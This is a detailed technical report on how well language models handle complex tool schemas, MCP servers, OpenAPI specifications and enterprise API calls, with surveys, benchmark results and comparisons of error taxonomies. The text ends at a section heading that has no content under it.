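# How Well Language Models Read Complex Tool Schemas and Tool Outputs

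## Tool schemas, tool calls and returned data

Tool use, or function calling, lets a language model operate external software. The model produces only text, so it cannot query a database or change a network setting itself. But it can write a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program can then run the request and return the result. A tool is any function or web service that a model can use this way. Developers also use the terms "function" and "API" (application programming interface). Some tools do one small thing, such as reporting the weather in a city. Others are enterprise interfaces, which companies use to manage cloud networks or customer records. An enterprise interface can take many arguments, some of them nested lists, with little documentation. How far a model's skill with the weather tool carries over to the enterprise interface depends on what the model reads and what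 it must write.

### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides tool calling into five steps. An application sends the model a request, along with definitions of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, giving a tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The application runs the matching code. It then sends the model a second request containing the tool's output, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a call to `get_weather` with "Paris" as the location, the application fetches a temperature of 25 and a unit of C, and the model puts these into a sentence.

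The model receives all of this as text. Anthropic builds a system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) that includes the tool definitions. OpenAI also puts definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models saw in training, and bills them as input tokens, the word fragments that models process. The tool output normally comes back as a string, and the developer decides whether it contains JSON, an error code or plain prose. All the information a model has about a tool therefore comes from the tool's definition, the conversation or the model's training.

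### JSON Schema, OpenAPI and the Model Context Protocol

A definition has a tool description, which explains in natural language what the tool does, and a tool schema, the machine-readable account of its parameters. The usual notation for the schema is JSON Schema. A simple weather tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one place",
  "inputSchema": {
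    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City or postal code"}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

Each entry under `properties` is a parameter, a named slot that the model fills with a value called an argument. The `type` keyword restricts an argument to a string, a number, a true-or-false value, an object (a set of named fields) or an array (a list). An `enum` restricts it further to a fixed set of values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit". Objects and arrays can contain other objects and arrays, and an argument that has its own fields is called a nested argument.

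According to JSON Schema's reference page *object*, a caller may by default leave out any field that the `required` list does not name, and may add fields that the schema does not mention unless its author sets `additionalProperties` to false. A schema can also include a conditional dependency, which makes one parameter required or restricted depending on the value of another. The page's example uses `if` and `then` to allow a "department" field only in a business address. Anthropic also lets developers add input examples to a tool definition. The model reads these sample arguments alongside the schema, and the API rejects any that do not match it.

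OpenAPI works at the level of a whole web service. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines a standard description of an HTTP API, one that people and programs can use without seeing the source code. Each operation has an entry with its parameters, request body and possible responses:

```yaml
/weather:
  get:
    operationId: getWeather
    parameters:
      - name: location
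        in: query
        required: true
        schema: {type: string}
    responses:
      '200': {description: Current conditions}
```

The `in` line records where the value goes in the web request. Only the program uses this information. A developer can convert each operation into a tool, but an automatic conversion cannot add explanations that are missing from the OpenAPI file.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which servers offer tools to models. Under the specification page Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the application asks a server for its definitions with a `tools/list` message and runs one with `tools/call`. In shortened form:

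```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather",
            "arguments": {"location": "Nairobi"}}}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a schema for a tool's input but makes the output schema optional, so a model may receive data with undescribed fields. Since its July 2026 revision, MCP has allowed tool definitions to use every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, including `if` and `then` (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol also keeps no session between calls. For example, a shopping cart server returns a `basket_id` when the model creates a basket, and the model must copy that identifier into every later call. Taking an argument from an earlier tool's output is called cross-call derivation.

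### A weather tool and a route query

For the weather tool above, the model has to work out one thing, which place the user means, and the user has usually just named it. An operation in Alibaba Cloud's networking service demands a good deal more. It lists the entries in a route table, which tells a router where to send traffic for each block of network addresses. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, a paper that introduces a benchmark of cloud-network calls, use the operation's Filters parameter to illustrate deep nesting: it is a list of objects, each of which holds a list. In the public documentation, Alibaba Cloud's *ListTransitRouterRouteEntries* (2025), the parameter has the name RouteFilter. Part of the operation, rendered as JSON Schema, would be:

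```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "TransitRouterRouteTableId": {"type": "string"},
    "TransitRouterRouteEntryType": {"enum": ["Propagated", "Static"]},
    "RouteFilter": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "Key": {"enum": ["PrefixExactMatchCidrs",
                           "LongestPrefixMatchCidrs",
                           "SubnetOfMatchCidrs",
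                           "SupernetOfMatchCidrs"]},
          "Value": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["TransitRouterRouteTableId"]
}
```

| | Weather tool | Route query |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level parameters | 1, required | 16, of which 1 required |
| Deepest argument | A string | Strings in a list, in an object, in a list |
| Sources of the values | The user's words | The user's words, fixed codes, an earlier call |
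| Rules between parameters | None | Several, in prose |
| Returned data | A temperature and conditions | Pages of records with up to 17 fields each |

Suppose an engineer asks for the active static routes in the production table that fall inside 10.0.0.0/8 or 172.16.0.0/12, two blocks of addresses. A correct set of arguments is short:

```json
{
  "TransitRouterRouteTableId": "vtb-example",
  "TransitRouterRouteEntryType": "Static",
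  "RouteFilter": [
    {"Key": "SubnetOfMatchCidrs",
     "Value": ["10.0.0.0/8", "172.16.0.0/12"]}
  ]
}
```

Almost every line of the call requires an inference. The engineer said "production table", but the tool needs an identifier that begins with `vtb-`, which the model would presumably look up with Alibaba Cloud's separate operation for listing route tables. "Fall inside" has to become the subnet code, because exact matching would miss every smaller block and the supernet code would look for larger blocks instead. Both address blocks belong in a single filter object, because Alibaba Cloud joins values within a filter by OR and separate filters by AND, and it rejects a request in which two filters share a key. The model can leave out the status only because the engineer wanted active routes, which are the default. If the engineer had asked for all routes, leaving it out would have silently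 dropped the rejected and standby ones.

The model must also leave out the thirteen parameters that the call above does not use. Two of them, `TransitRouterRouteEntryNextHopType` and `TransitRouterRouteEntryNextHopResourceType`, have the same description, "The next hop type", and differ only in the values they accept. Alibaba Cloud has deprecated another, which filters by address block, in favour of RouteFilter. A search by route name conflicts with every other query condition except a search by route ID. A programmer would find these rules by reading the page, but a model can find them only if the tool's definition includes that text.

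### Where a misreading can arise

A model can make errors at four steps: choosing the tool, structuring the call, choosing the argument values and reading the output. Choosing the tool is easy when the options are a weather function and a few unrelated ones. It is harder in a cloud catalogue, where one operation lists route tables and another, whose name differs by a word, lists the entries in a route table.

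A call is schema-valid, or has the right shape, when its fields, types and nesting follow the schema, even if its values are wrong. A model that writes `"Value": "10.0.0.0/8"`, without the brackets that make a list, gets the shape wrong. A model that picks `SupernetOfMatchCidrs` for the engineer's question makes a value error, because the call is schema-valid but its query is not the one the task requires. Under MCP, a server reports a badly formatted date or an out-of-range number as an error, and the Model Context Protocol specification advises applications to pass that message to the model so that it can correct itself. The supernet query breaks no rule, so the server would run it and return routes or an empty list, with nothing to signal a mistake.

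Yu and colleagues trace value errors to deep nesting, conditional dependencies and cross-call derivation. In one of their examples of a conditional dependency, a `NextHopId` field becomes required when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". JSON Schema can express such a rule, but they report that public schemas of production APIs rarely do so and instead state the rule in a field's description, where the model has to find it. Cross-call derivation is difficult because the model has to search an earlier output that may be dozens of fields wide and several layers deep.

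After making a correct call, a model can still misread the output, as the route query shows. The service returns 20 entries at a time unless the caller asks for more, and includes a `NextToken` field whenever there are further pages. A model that ignores the token and counts only the entries on the first page will report too few routes. Each entry has one field for the ID of the network connection at the next hop and another for the ID of the resource behind it, and a later call may need either. Some fields, including the route's name, appear only for static routes, so a missing name does not indicate an error. Alibaba Cloud states that a black-hole route, which discards its traffic, is returned without a next-hop ID, but the sample response on the same page includes a black-hole route with one.

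### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents most structural errors in a model's output. A model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples one. Nothing in this process prevents a stray brace or a misspelled field name. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a version of constrained decoding in which the software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for well-formed text that can describe nested structures. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if a schema has a single numeric field named `value`, the grammar allows an opening brace at the start of the output but not after the model has written `{"val`.

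In the route query, this prevents the model from writing RouteFilter as a bare string or inventing a fifth key. It doesn't help the model choose among the four existing keys, and it accepts any string as a table ID. The grammar is built from the schema alone, not the engineer's question, so the model must still choose among the legal values. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that the values can still contain mistakes.

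OpenAI offers constrained decoding as strict mode, which requires the developer to mark every field as required and to make a field optional by letting it be null. A strict version of the route query would therefore have the model write all 16 top-level fields, most of them null. Strict mode also supports only part of JSON Schema, a common limitation of constrained decoding. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that popular implementations handled as little as 50% of real-world schemas, partly because some schemas contain rules that no context-free grammar can express.

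The technique can prevent only those failures in which a call violates the schema. In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, Yu and colleagues found that only 2.1% of the failed calls did so. If that figure held elsewhere, perfect schema enforcement would still leave about 98% of failures.

### Scoring a call

Studies of tool use need a rule for marking a call right or wrong, and many compare it with a reference call that the researchers have checked. Exact match counts a call as right only if every argument equals the reference. Field-level F1 gives partial credit. Yu and colleagues compute it by flattening both calls into pairs of a path and a value, so that each string in a nested list becomes a separate pair labelled with its position. Precision is the share of the model's pairs that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's pairs that the model produced,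 and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reference call has ten fields and the model gets nine right but puts a wrong value in the tenth, exact match is 0. Precision and recall are both 9/10, so F1 is 0.9. If the model had left out the tenth field, precision would be 9/9 and F1 about 0.95, because a wrong value counts as both an extra field-value pair and a missing one, while an omission counts only as a missing pair.

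Both scores can mislead. F1 weights all fields equally, so a wrong table ID, which ruins the query, lowers the score no more than a wrong page size. Exact match can fail a call that would have worked. For example, if the reference omits the route status and the model writes "Active", the service does the same thing either way, but the call scores 0 unless the benchmark accepts alternatives.

Exact match also falls as calls get longer, even when the model is equally good at every argument. If each argument is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a call with n arguments is entirely right with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 95% for one argument, about 44% for 16, and about 12% for 41. Expected precision and recall stay at 95% at any length, provided that every error is a wrong value and not a missing or extra field. To get 95% of its 16-argument calls entirely right, a model would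 need to get each argument right about 99.7% of the time.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because real errors cluster. A model that misunderstands how filters combine will get several fields of the same call wrong, and a table ID is harder to get right than a page size. With 16 arguments and the same 95% average, the share of fully correct calls could be anywhere from 20%, if each error fell in a different call, to 95%, if every incorrect call had all its arguments wrong. Yu and colleagues recorded an extreme case on one benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given no examples in its prompt, failed to produce calls that a program could parse. An unparseable call loses all its fields at once, so the model's F1 of 10.6% was not far above its exact match of 5.7%. With three examples in the prompt, exact match rose to 61.6% and F1 to 83.9%.

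## How complex the tools given to agents are

Most of the tools that developers publish for agents are closer in complexity to the weather tool than to the route query. Only a small share have deep nesting or huge outputs. This evidence comes from surveys that count properties of available tools, nearly all of which are public.

Even public tools take some effort to count. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that none of the 72,606 version records in MCP's official server registry contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. Researchers must either run each server and request its tools or extract the definitions from its source code. For *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) used listings from 17 online marketplaces to find 124,267 distinct servers, then extracted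 1,328,233 tools from their source code. About a fifth of these tools lacked a readable description or a signature, the line of code that lists a tool's parameters. Surveys that look more closely at individual tools use much smaller samples, some of them over a year old.

### Microsoft's survey of running servers

In September 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reported on 1,470 MCP servers. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry that listed more than 7,000, and hand-picked popular ones from another, Docker MCP Hub. They launched each server, dropped any that failed to start, offered nothing or duplicated another, and recorded the definitions of the remaining servers' 12,643 tools. For each server, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote and ran a test plan meant to call every tool at least once.

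Microsoft measured the depth of each tool's input schema. A tool with no parameters has depth 0. At depth 1, the parameters have names but no annotations, such as a type or description. At depth 2, they have names and annotations. At depth 3 or more, some parameters contain annotated fields of their own. The mean depth was 2.24, the median 2 and the maximum 20. The weather tool has a depth of 2, while the route query, with its list of filter objects, would score at least 3. The measure is rough because it mixes nesting with documentation. A tool rises from 1 to 2 when its developer adds a type, although the correct call stays the same. The measure also leaves out the number of parameters.

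Most servers offered four or fewer tools, but the largest offered 256 and the next ten offered more than 100 each. Together, these eleven servers supplied about a tenth of all the tools in the depth figures.

Outputs varied even more. Microsoft got successful results from 1,312 tools and calculated the average output length for each. The median of these averages was 98 tokens, and the mean was 4,431. The highest was 557,766 tokens, more than fits in GPT-5's context window. Sixteen tools averaged over 128,000 tokens each, and together they made up more than a third of the sum of all the averages.

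These lengths cover only about a tenth of the surveyed tools. Many of the most popular servers connect to services that require a login, so Microsoft could read their definitions but often could not test the tools. Enterprise systems would normally require a login too. The lengths also depend on the calls GPT-4.1 made, since a broad search returns more than a narrow one.

The tests also exposed a problem with error reporting. MCP gives servers a flag for marking a result as an error, but GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results without the flag (59%) described an error in their text. One academic search tool returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." An application that relied on the flag would have treated such messages as ordinary data. The 59% figure does not measure how many tools are broken, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the test calls and some of the errors may reflect its own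 bad arguments or missing credentials. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a similar exercise on 1,520 Smithery servers. Its researchers could connect to 627 of them without buying access or obtaining specific keys, and 2,763 of the 8,233 tools they called passed a quality check.

Any survey that runs servers leaves out those that don't run. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured this effect by trying 400 servers drawn at random from the official registry, once each and without credentials. Just under half started and responded, 37.5% failed, and 13.3% needed credentials. In a hand-picked set of 24 servers, two-thirds worked. The 195 working servers from the random draw offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal schema error, such as an invalid type. The median was eight tools per server, at least twice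 the median in Microsoft's sample, so even this basic figure varies with the date and the sampling method. Afsar tested only servers that run locally from one package system, which make up about 31% of the registry.

### Defects in tool descriptions

Even a valid, shallow schema can have a description that is wrong. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such defects in 10,831 MCP servers collected from five public sources by March 2025. They extracted each tool's description and the code that implements it, then used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to compare the two, list discrepancies and omissions, and sort them into categories. They grouped the resulting 18 kinds of defect under four dimensions of quality.

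| Dimension | What a good description does | Most frequent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the code | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137) |
| Functionality | Makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it | Repeated tool name (7,894); confusing purpose (3,572); no conditions for use (2,972) |
| Information completeness | Covers parameters, returned values and side effects | Returned values not described (3,093); parameter not described (1,285) |
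| Conciseness | Omits what the model does not need | Irrelevant detail (2,904); too many technical terms (467) |

Wrong parameter meanings were 17 times as common as wrong parameter types, of which there were 203. Schema validation would catch few of these defects. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports the same gap in descriptions of returned values. In its separate count, only 234 of 1,856 MCP tools (13%) declared the optional output schema.

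The counts are less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues convert the 7,894 repeated names to 73% of servers but describe the 2,904 cases of irrelevant detail as tools, so it is unclear whether every count can be converted to a share of servers. A repeated name is also harmless until an application loads two servers that share it. Microsoft found a tool called "search" on 32 servers, but few users would install even two of those. Wang and colleagues' labels came from a small model, and they report no check of the labels against human judgement. Totals also depend on how a defect is defined. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hasan and colleagues found at least one defect in the descriptions of 97.1% of 856 tools.

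Wang and colleagues also ran two experiments on whether these qualities affect which tool a model selects. In both, gpt-4o-mini chose among tools labelled with random identifiers, so it had to rely on the descriptions. In the first, for each of ten types of server, they kept the code fixed, varied one dimension of the description at a time, and generated 100 requests, ranging from "Read file" to requests that gave a full path and a reason. A good description of the tool's function raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9% and completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%, while conciseness added only 1.5 percentage points. Completeness raised the rate more for detailed requests (8.3 points) than for brief ones (3.6 points).

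The second experiment used real servers in ten fields, such as file systems and calendars. In each field, the researchers took five servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of only one to meet their standard. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, ranging from 65% to 81% across fields. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but they did not measure how often the model picked the same server before the rewrite, so the real gain could be larger or smaller. Choosing another server was not a mistake, because all five could do the job. The experiment shows how a developer might win users from competing servers, but the researchers did not test whether the model then filled in the arguments correctly.

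### Parameters and dependencies in OpenAPI specifications

MCP servers expose a simplified version of the software behind them. Among 114 official servers, Mastouri and colleagues found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's existing web API. In the 42 servers whose tools they could compare with the vendor's OpenAPI specification, the median server exposed 19% of the API's operations. For APIs with more than 300 operations, the median was 6%. Developers exposed 15% of all operations but only 10% of those with a request body, which is where nested data usually goes. An agent with access to the full API would therefore face harder operations than those found in surveys of MCP servers.

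*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of such specifications, covers 2,501 public OpenAPI documents containing 79,539 operations. It counts 721,320 parameters, or about nine per operation, treating each single value at the bottom of a nested structure as one parameter. Of these, 29.4% had no description, only 7.5% had a list of allowed values, and 15.2% had any constraint that software could check, such as a list, a format or a numeric limit. Many parameters, such as a person's name, need no constraint. A clearer sign of trouble is that 40.1% of documents state at least one rule in a description but omit it from the schema. However, the average document has nearly 300 parameters, so even rare omissions can affect many documents. The audit detected such omissions in only about 2% of parameters, although its deliberately conservative pattern matching may have missed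 some.

Li and colleagues repeated the audit on 469 commercial endpoints available through Monid, a service they are affiliated with. For 2.4% of parameters, the allowed values appeared only in prose, eight times the rate in the public documents. They suggest that programs generate many public specifications from source code and copy the allowed values automatically, whereas people who write definitions for agents tend to put the values in a sentence.

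Parameter counts also depend on whether a parser follows references to shared definitions. OpenAPI lets many operations refer to one common parameter, and a parser that ignores the references misses most of its uses. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) reports that GitHub's count of required parameters rose from 67 to 1,721 once the parser followed these references. Even a complete specification can be wrong. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) cites a test of 91 public specifications in which 40% produced errors when a correct client called the real API. Some of the errors came from faults in the specification and others from faults in the service.

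OpenAPI 3.0 had no way to express dependencies between parameters, so these need a different kind of survey. In *Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs*, Martin-Lopez, Segura and colleagues (2020) summarise their own review of 2,557 operations in 40 industrial APIs, including those of YouTube, PayPal and Amazon S3. They identified 633 dependencies and sorted them into seven types.

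| Dependency | Share of the 633 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter requires another | 35% | GitHub: `content_id` requires `content_type` |
| At most one of a set | 18% | Flickr: `single_photo`, `count` or neither |
| Exactly one of a set | 17% | Last.fm: an artist's name or identifier |
| Arithmetic or comparison | 17% | Twitter: `max_id` must be at least `since_id` |
| All of a set or none | 6% | Yelp: latitude and longitude |
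| A combination of types | 4% | Stripe: a trial end date requires either a subscription or a list of its items |
| At least one of a set | 3% | Google Maps: a search text, a place type or both |

The dependencies appeared in 85% of the APIs but only 9.7% of the operations, and affected operations had an average of 2.6 each. Most dependencies involved two parameters of a read operation, though some involved as many as ten. An agent with access to a whole API will probably have some tools with these dependencies, but it may never encounter one if it makes only a few simple calls. The review is more than six years old and covers well-known commercial services, whose documentation is probably better than that of most internal systems.

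### One company's internal APIs

Lima, Pinheiro and Menezes (2026), in *Making OpenAPI Documentation Agent-Ready*, studied 16 internal production APIs, with about 600 endpoints, that an industrial research institute wanted to offer to agents through MCP. The researchers had an open-weight model, gpt-oss:120b, look for defects in each endpoint's specification. It found poorly specified inputs in 88% of endpoints and poorly explained responses in all of them. A common response had a field called `data` that could hold any JSON, and some of the developers who had written these endpoints could not say what the field might contain without rereading the code. The model's F1 was 0.92 on 60 endpoints that two experts had also labelled. However, because every endpoint had poorly explained responses, that defect cannot help to identify the difficult endpoints. Some of the institute's developers also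 defended their short summaries as sufficient for colleagues who knew the system.

The prevalence of a defect does not show how many calls fail because of it. In a small trial by Lima and colleagues, agents attempted ten tasks with ten endpoints. With the original documentation, the agents failed at planning in about 70% of the tasks and executed none of the endpoints successfully. With fuller documentation, they planned 90% of the tasks correctly. Each task ran only once with each version of the documentation, so the researchers treat the result as indicative.

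A tool's complexity only weakly predicts whether models will fail to use it correctly. In tests on seven MCP servers, *Agent Seer* (2026) reports lower tool-calling scores where tools had more parameters. But the correlation across the 222 individual tools was −0.29, so the number of parameters accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

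## Tests on real enterprise APIs and the errors they record

The most direct way to test whether a model can use an enterprise API is to have it call the API. Researchers seldom do this with commercial systems because, as *EnterpriseSynth* points out, access controls, rate limits and the risk of changing production data make it difficult. IBM Research published the most detailed attempt in April 2025, using two models from mid-2024. Its error rates are out of date, but studies of newer models still find the same kinds of error.

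### IBM's test cases

*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested 88 operations from three commercial products. FreshService handles support tickets, Dun and Bradstreet supplies business data, and Salesloft helps sales teams manage their contacts.

| Product | Operations | Input parameters | Output parameters | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
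| FreshService | 14 | 0–16 | 4–34 | 134 |
| Dun and Bradstreet | 23 | 1–13 | 8–116 | 273 |
| Salesloft | 51 | 0–41 | 5–107 | 340 |

The researchers converted each operation's OpenAPI entry into a tool. A language model then wrote several sets of arguments for each tool, some with only the required parameters, some with all of them and some with a selection. The researchers sent each set to the live service and kept the result as a reference. Another model turned each of the 747 sets into a request in English. The agent received the request and ten tools from the same product whose descriptions were most similar to the right tool's, and had to reconstruct the original call.

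Llama-3.1-405B, one of the two models under test, scored each request from 1 to 5 for how accurately the request conveyed the arguments. It agreed with human raters on 89% of a sample. The researchers kept the 629 requests with high scores, so nearly every value the agent needed was in the text. This makes the task easier than the route query, where the model had to look up an identifier. The study therefore mostly measures the narrow skill of putting given values into the right fields in the right form. Some requests were also odd, such as one that gave "Paris" as a location ID and another that asked for a support ticket with a status of 302.

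### Error rates in 629 runs

Mistral-Large completed 53% of the runs without an error, and Llama-3.1-405B completed 35%. Bandlamudi and colleagues sorted the failures into ten classes. A run could count under several classes but only once under each.

| Error | Example | Mistral-Large | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Updating a note when the user wanted a list of notes | 3% | 1% |
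| Unproductive repeated calls | Looping after a bare "Bad request" message | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong type | The string "Image" for the list ["Image"] | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong value | "DESC order" for "DESC" | 18% | 44% |
| Missing parameter | A required field left out | 9% | 19% |
| Invented parameter | `show_assigned_departments` for `cansee_assigned_department` | 1% | 8% |
| Malformed output | A reply that the software could not parse | 4% | 2% |
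| Output too long | A result beyond the model's token limit | 1% | 0% |
| Access refused | Bad credentials | 1% | 1% |
| Service failure | A server that was down | 1% | 1% |

Both agents nearly always found the right tool, even among ten similar ones, but made errors filling in its parameters. Llama's error rates add up to 124% of runs, though only 65% of its runs failed, so each failed run had almost two classes of error on average, compared with 1.3 for Mistral-Large.

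Some of these errors are trivial. In one case the agent passed a page size of "100" as a string, and wrote "priority" where the reference had "Priority". In another it changed "john doe" to "John Doe". A tolerant service might accept any of these. Bandlamudi and colleagues do not separate rejected calls from accepted ones, so the share of calls that would have worked in practice may be higher than 53% and 35%.

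The malformed-output class is also doubtful. Bandlamudi and colleagues define it as a failure to interpret what the tool returned, but their example is a log entry that begins "Could not parse LLM output". That wording suggests the agent software instead failed to parse the model's reply.

### Requests in natural language

The first requests the researchers generated sounded robotic. One asked to update a requester "with time format as 14:14:14, time zone as UTC+04:00" and listed ten more fields the same way. Such a request almost spells out the call, because it names each parameter next to its value. To get more natural requests, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Granite-3B, and had Llama-3.1-405B score all the requests for fluency. One fluent request gave a home address and a work address in ordinary sentences, so the agent had to work out which field each belonged in.

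| Fluency score | Error-free runs | Type errors | Value errors | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 68% | 32% | 29% | 2% |
| 5 | 65% | 32% | 31% | 1% |

Natural phrasing made arguments harder to fill but barely affected the choice of tool. This trend is more reliable than the absolute figures. Every row is better than the overall results of 53% and 35%, so no mixture of the rows could produce them. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy or name the model behind the fluency figures. The researchers also didn't test the same calls with both more and less natural phrasing, so some of the 27-point gap between the top and bottom rows could come from differences in the calls themselves.

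### Adding one input example

Bandlamudi and colleagues ran Mistral-Large twice on the 134 FreshService cases, once with the ordinary tool definition and once with a sample call added. The share of error-free runs rose from 11% to 76%. Type errors fell from 50% to 10% and value errors from 33% to 7%. Missing parameters and invented ones each fell from 21% to 1%.

The paper illustrates the change with a request for a support ticket from the address hy@wd.net. Leaving out two text fields that were the same in both calls, the agent wrote this without an example:

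```json
{"status": 302, "priority": 16, "requester": {"email": "hy@wd.net"}}
```

With an example in the definition, it wrote:

```json
{"status": "302", "priority": "16", "email": "hy@wdy.net"}
```

The second call drops the `requester` object the agent had invented and uses strings, as the tool expected. But it changes the domain in the user's email address from wd.net to wdy.net. Bandlamudi and colleagues present this call as free of the earlier problems and do not mention the new one. If a service accepted the call, the ticket would contain the wrong address without any warning.

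The size of the gain is specific to this test. The sample call came from the same generator as the test cases, so it showed the model patterns typical of the generator as well as the tool's structure. A real user's request would match the sample less closely. The experiment also covers only one model and one product, and the paper does not state whether the definitions in the 629 runs included examples.

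### Newer runs on enterprise APIs

In a follow-up, an IBM group that includes some of these researchers tested models on Salesloft and on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*). The models again chose the right Salesloft tool almost every time. Accuracy on Kubernetes was about 10% lower. Its 86 tools take at most seven parameters each, but many have similar names and their request bodies are nested.

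The follow-up helps explain Llama's type errors. Llama-3.1-405B often treated every parameter as a string, and better documentation did not fix this. Granite-8B, a far smaller model, made almost no type errors, so these errors reflect the particular model more than a general limit on ability. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern on simpler tools, where most models mainly produced wrong values but Llama-3.1-8B produced many wrong types.

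*EnterpriseSynth*, from October 2026, includes tests on specifications that its authors wrote for fictional company systems, so that no model could have seen them in training. The tests never call a live API. In a separate check by a language model, a fine-tuned version of the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B had an accuracy of 48.9% when only the choice of operation counted and 21.3% when the arguments counted too. Because the model is so small, these figures are weak evidence about current systems. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 93% and 100% on well-known public APIs, but it had written the 45 requests itself, and the argument score measured only whether the arguments were complete and had the right types.

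None of these studies repeats IBM's test cases on a current frontier model, but indirect evidence suggests that the mix of errors has changed. Schema violations were rare in Yu and colleagues' audit of frontier models, so the type errors that made up much of IBM's count must have been rare too. Some newer models also seldom omit required parameters. On the hardest tasks in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses unfamiliar tools, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted a required parameter an average of 0.3 times per task and GPT-5.4 1.1 times, while MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4. Value errors are still the most important of IBM's findings, as later benchmarks of argument accuracy confirm.

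### Three ways to sort the same errors

Two other studies have produced error schemes that overlap with IBM's. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSCAN*, tested 13 models on 150 requests in fields such as films, patents and spaceflight, and defined seven classes of error. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, defined five after reading records of an agent at work. Three annotators revised those five classes until they almost always agreed. Classes with similar names cover different errors from one scheme to another.

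| What the agent did | IBM | ToolScan | Butterfly Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called an unsuitable tool | Incorrect tool | Insufficient API calls, in one example | Outside the scheme |
| Stopped before finishing the task | No class | Insufficient API calls | Outside the scheme |
| Omitted a required parameter | Missing parameter | Incorrect argument value | Missing information |
| Added a real parameter that nobody asked for | No class | No class | Redundant information |
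| Invented a parameter name | Incorrect parameter | Incorrect argument name | Hallucination name |
| Used the wrong type | Type mismatch | Incorrect argument type | Specification mismatch |
| Used an invalid format or range | Value mismatch | Incorrect argument value | Specification mismatch |
| Used a valid value that was wrong for the task | Value mismatch | Incorrect argument value | Task deviation |

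The first row of the table can mislead a reader who compares totals, because ToolScan has a class for function names that do not exist but none for choosing the wrong function from the list. When a model called `get_patent_with_title` although the request needed `get_patent_with_title_and_date`, Kokane and colleagues counted it as insufficient API calls, which they found to be the most common of the seven error classes. ToolScan's scores are shares without the error, so higher is better. GPT-4, the best model, scored 0.84 on this class, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for wrong values, types and names. Part of that shortfall comes from choosing the wrong tool, which IBM would have recorded under a different heading.

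The difference between the last two rows matters for remedies because constrained decoding can prevent only invalid values. Xiong and colleagues put the two kinds of failure in separate classes, but IBM and ToolScan combine them. IBM's 18% and 44% for value errors therefore do not show how many of those errors a stricter schema would have prevented. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) separates schema violations from wrong values in well-formed calls, but its instructions to the grading model also mention wrong types under wrong values. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise tasks, uses a single class for wrong names, wrong types, wrong structure and data in the wrong field, such as a meeting's location in its summary.

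In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) cite the overlap between IBM's and ToolScan's schemes as support for treating such errors as one natural group. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may partly come from shared sources. Bandlamudi and colleagues built the IBM scheme by extending the classes in two existing benchmarks, including the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

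The most common type of error also depends on the task. Each of IBM's requests described one call in full, so the arguments were the main remaining source of error. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reports that redundant calls and wrong tool choices were more common than parameter errors in every model. For example, Grok-4 had a wrong-tool rate of 24%.

### From error class to cause

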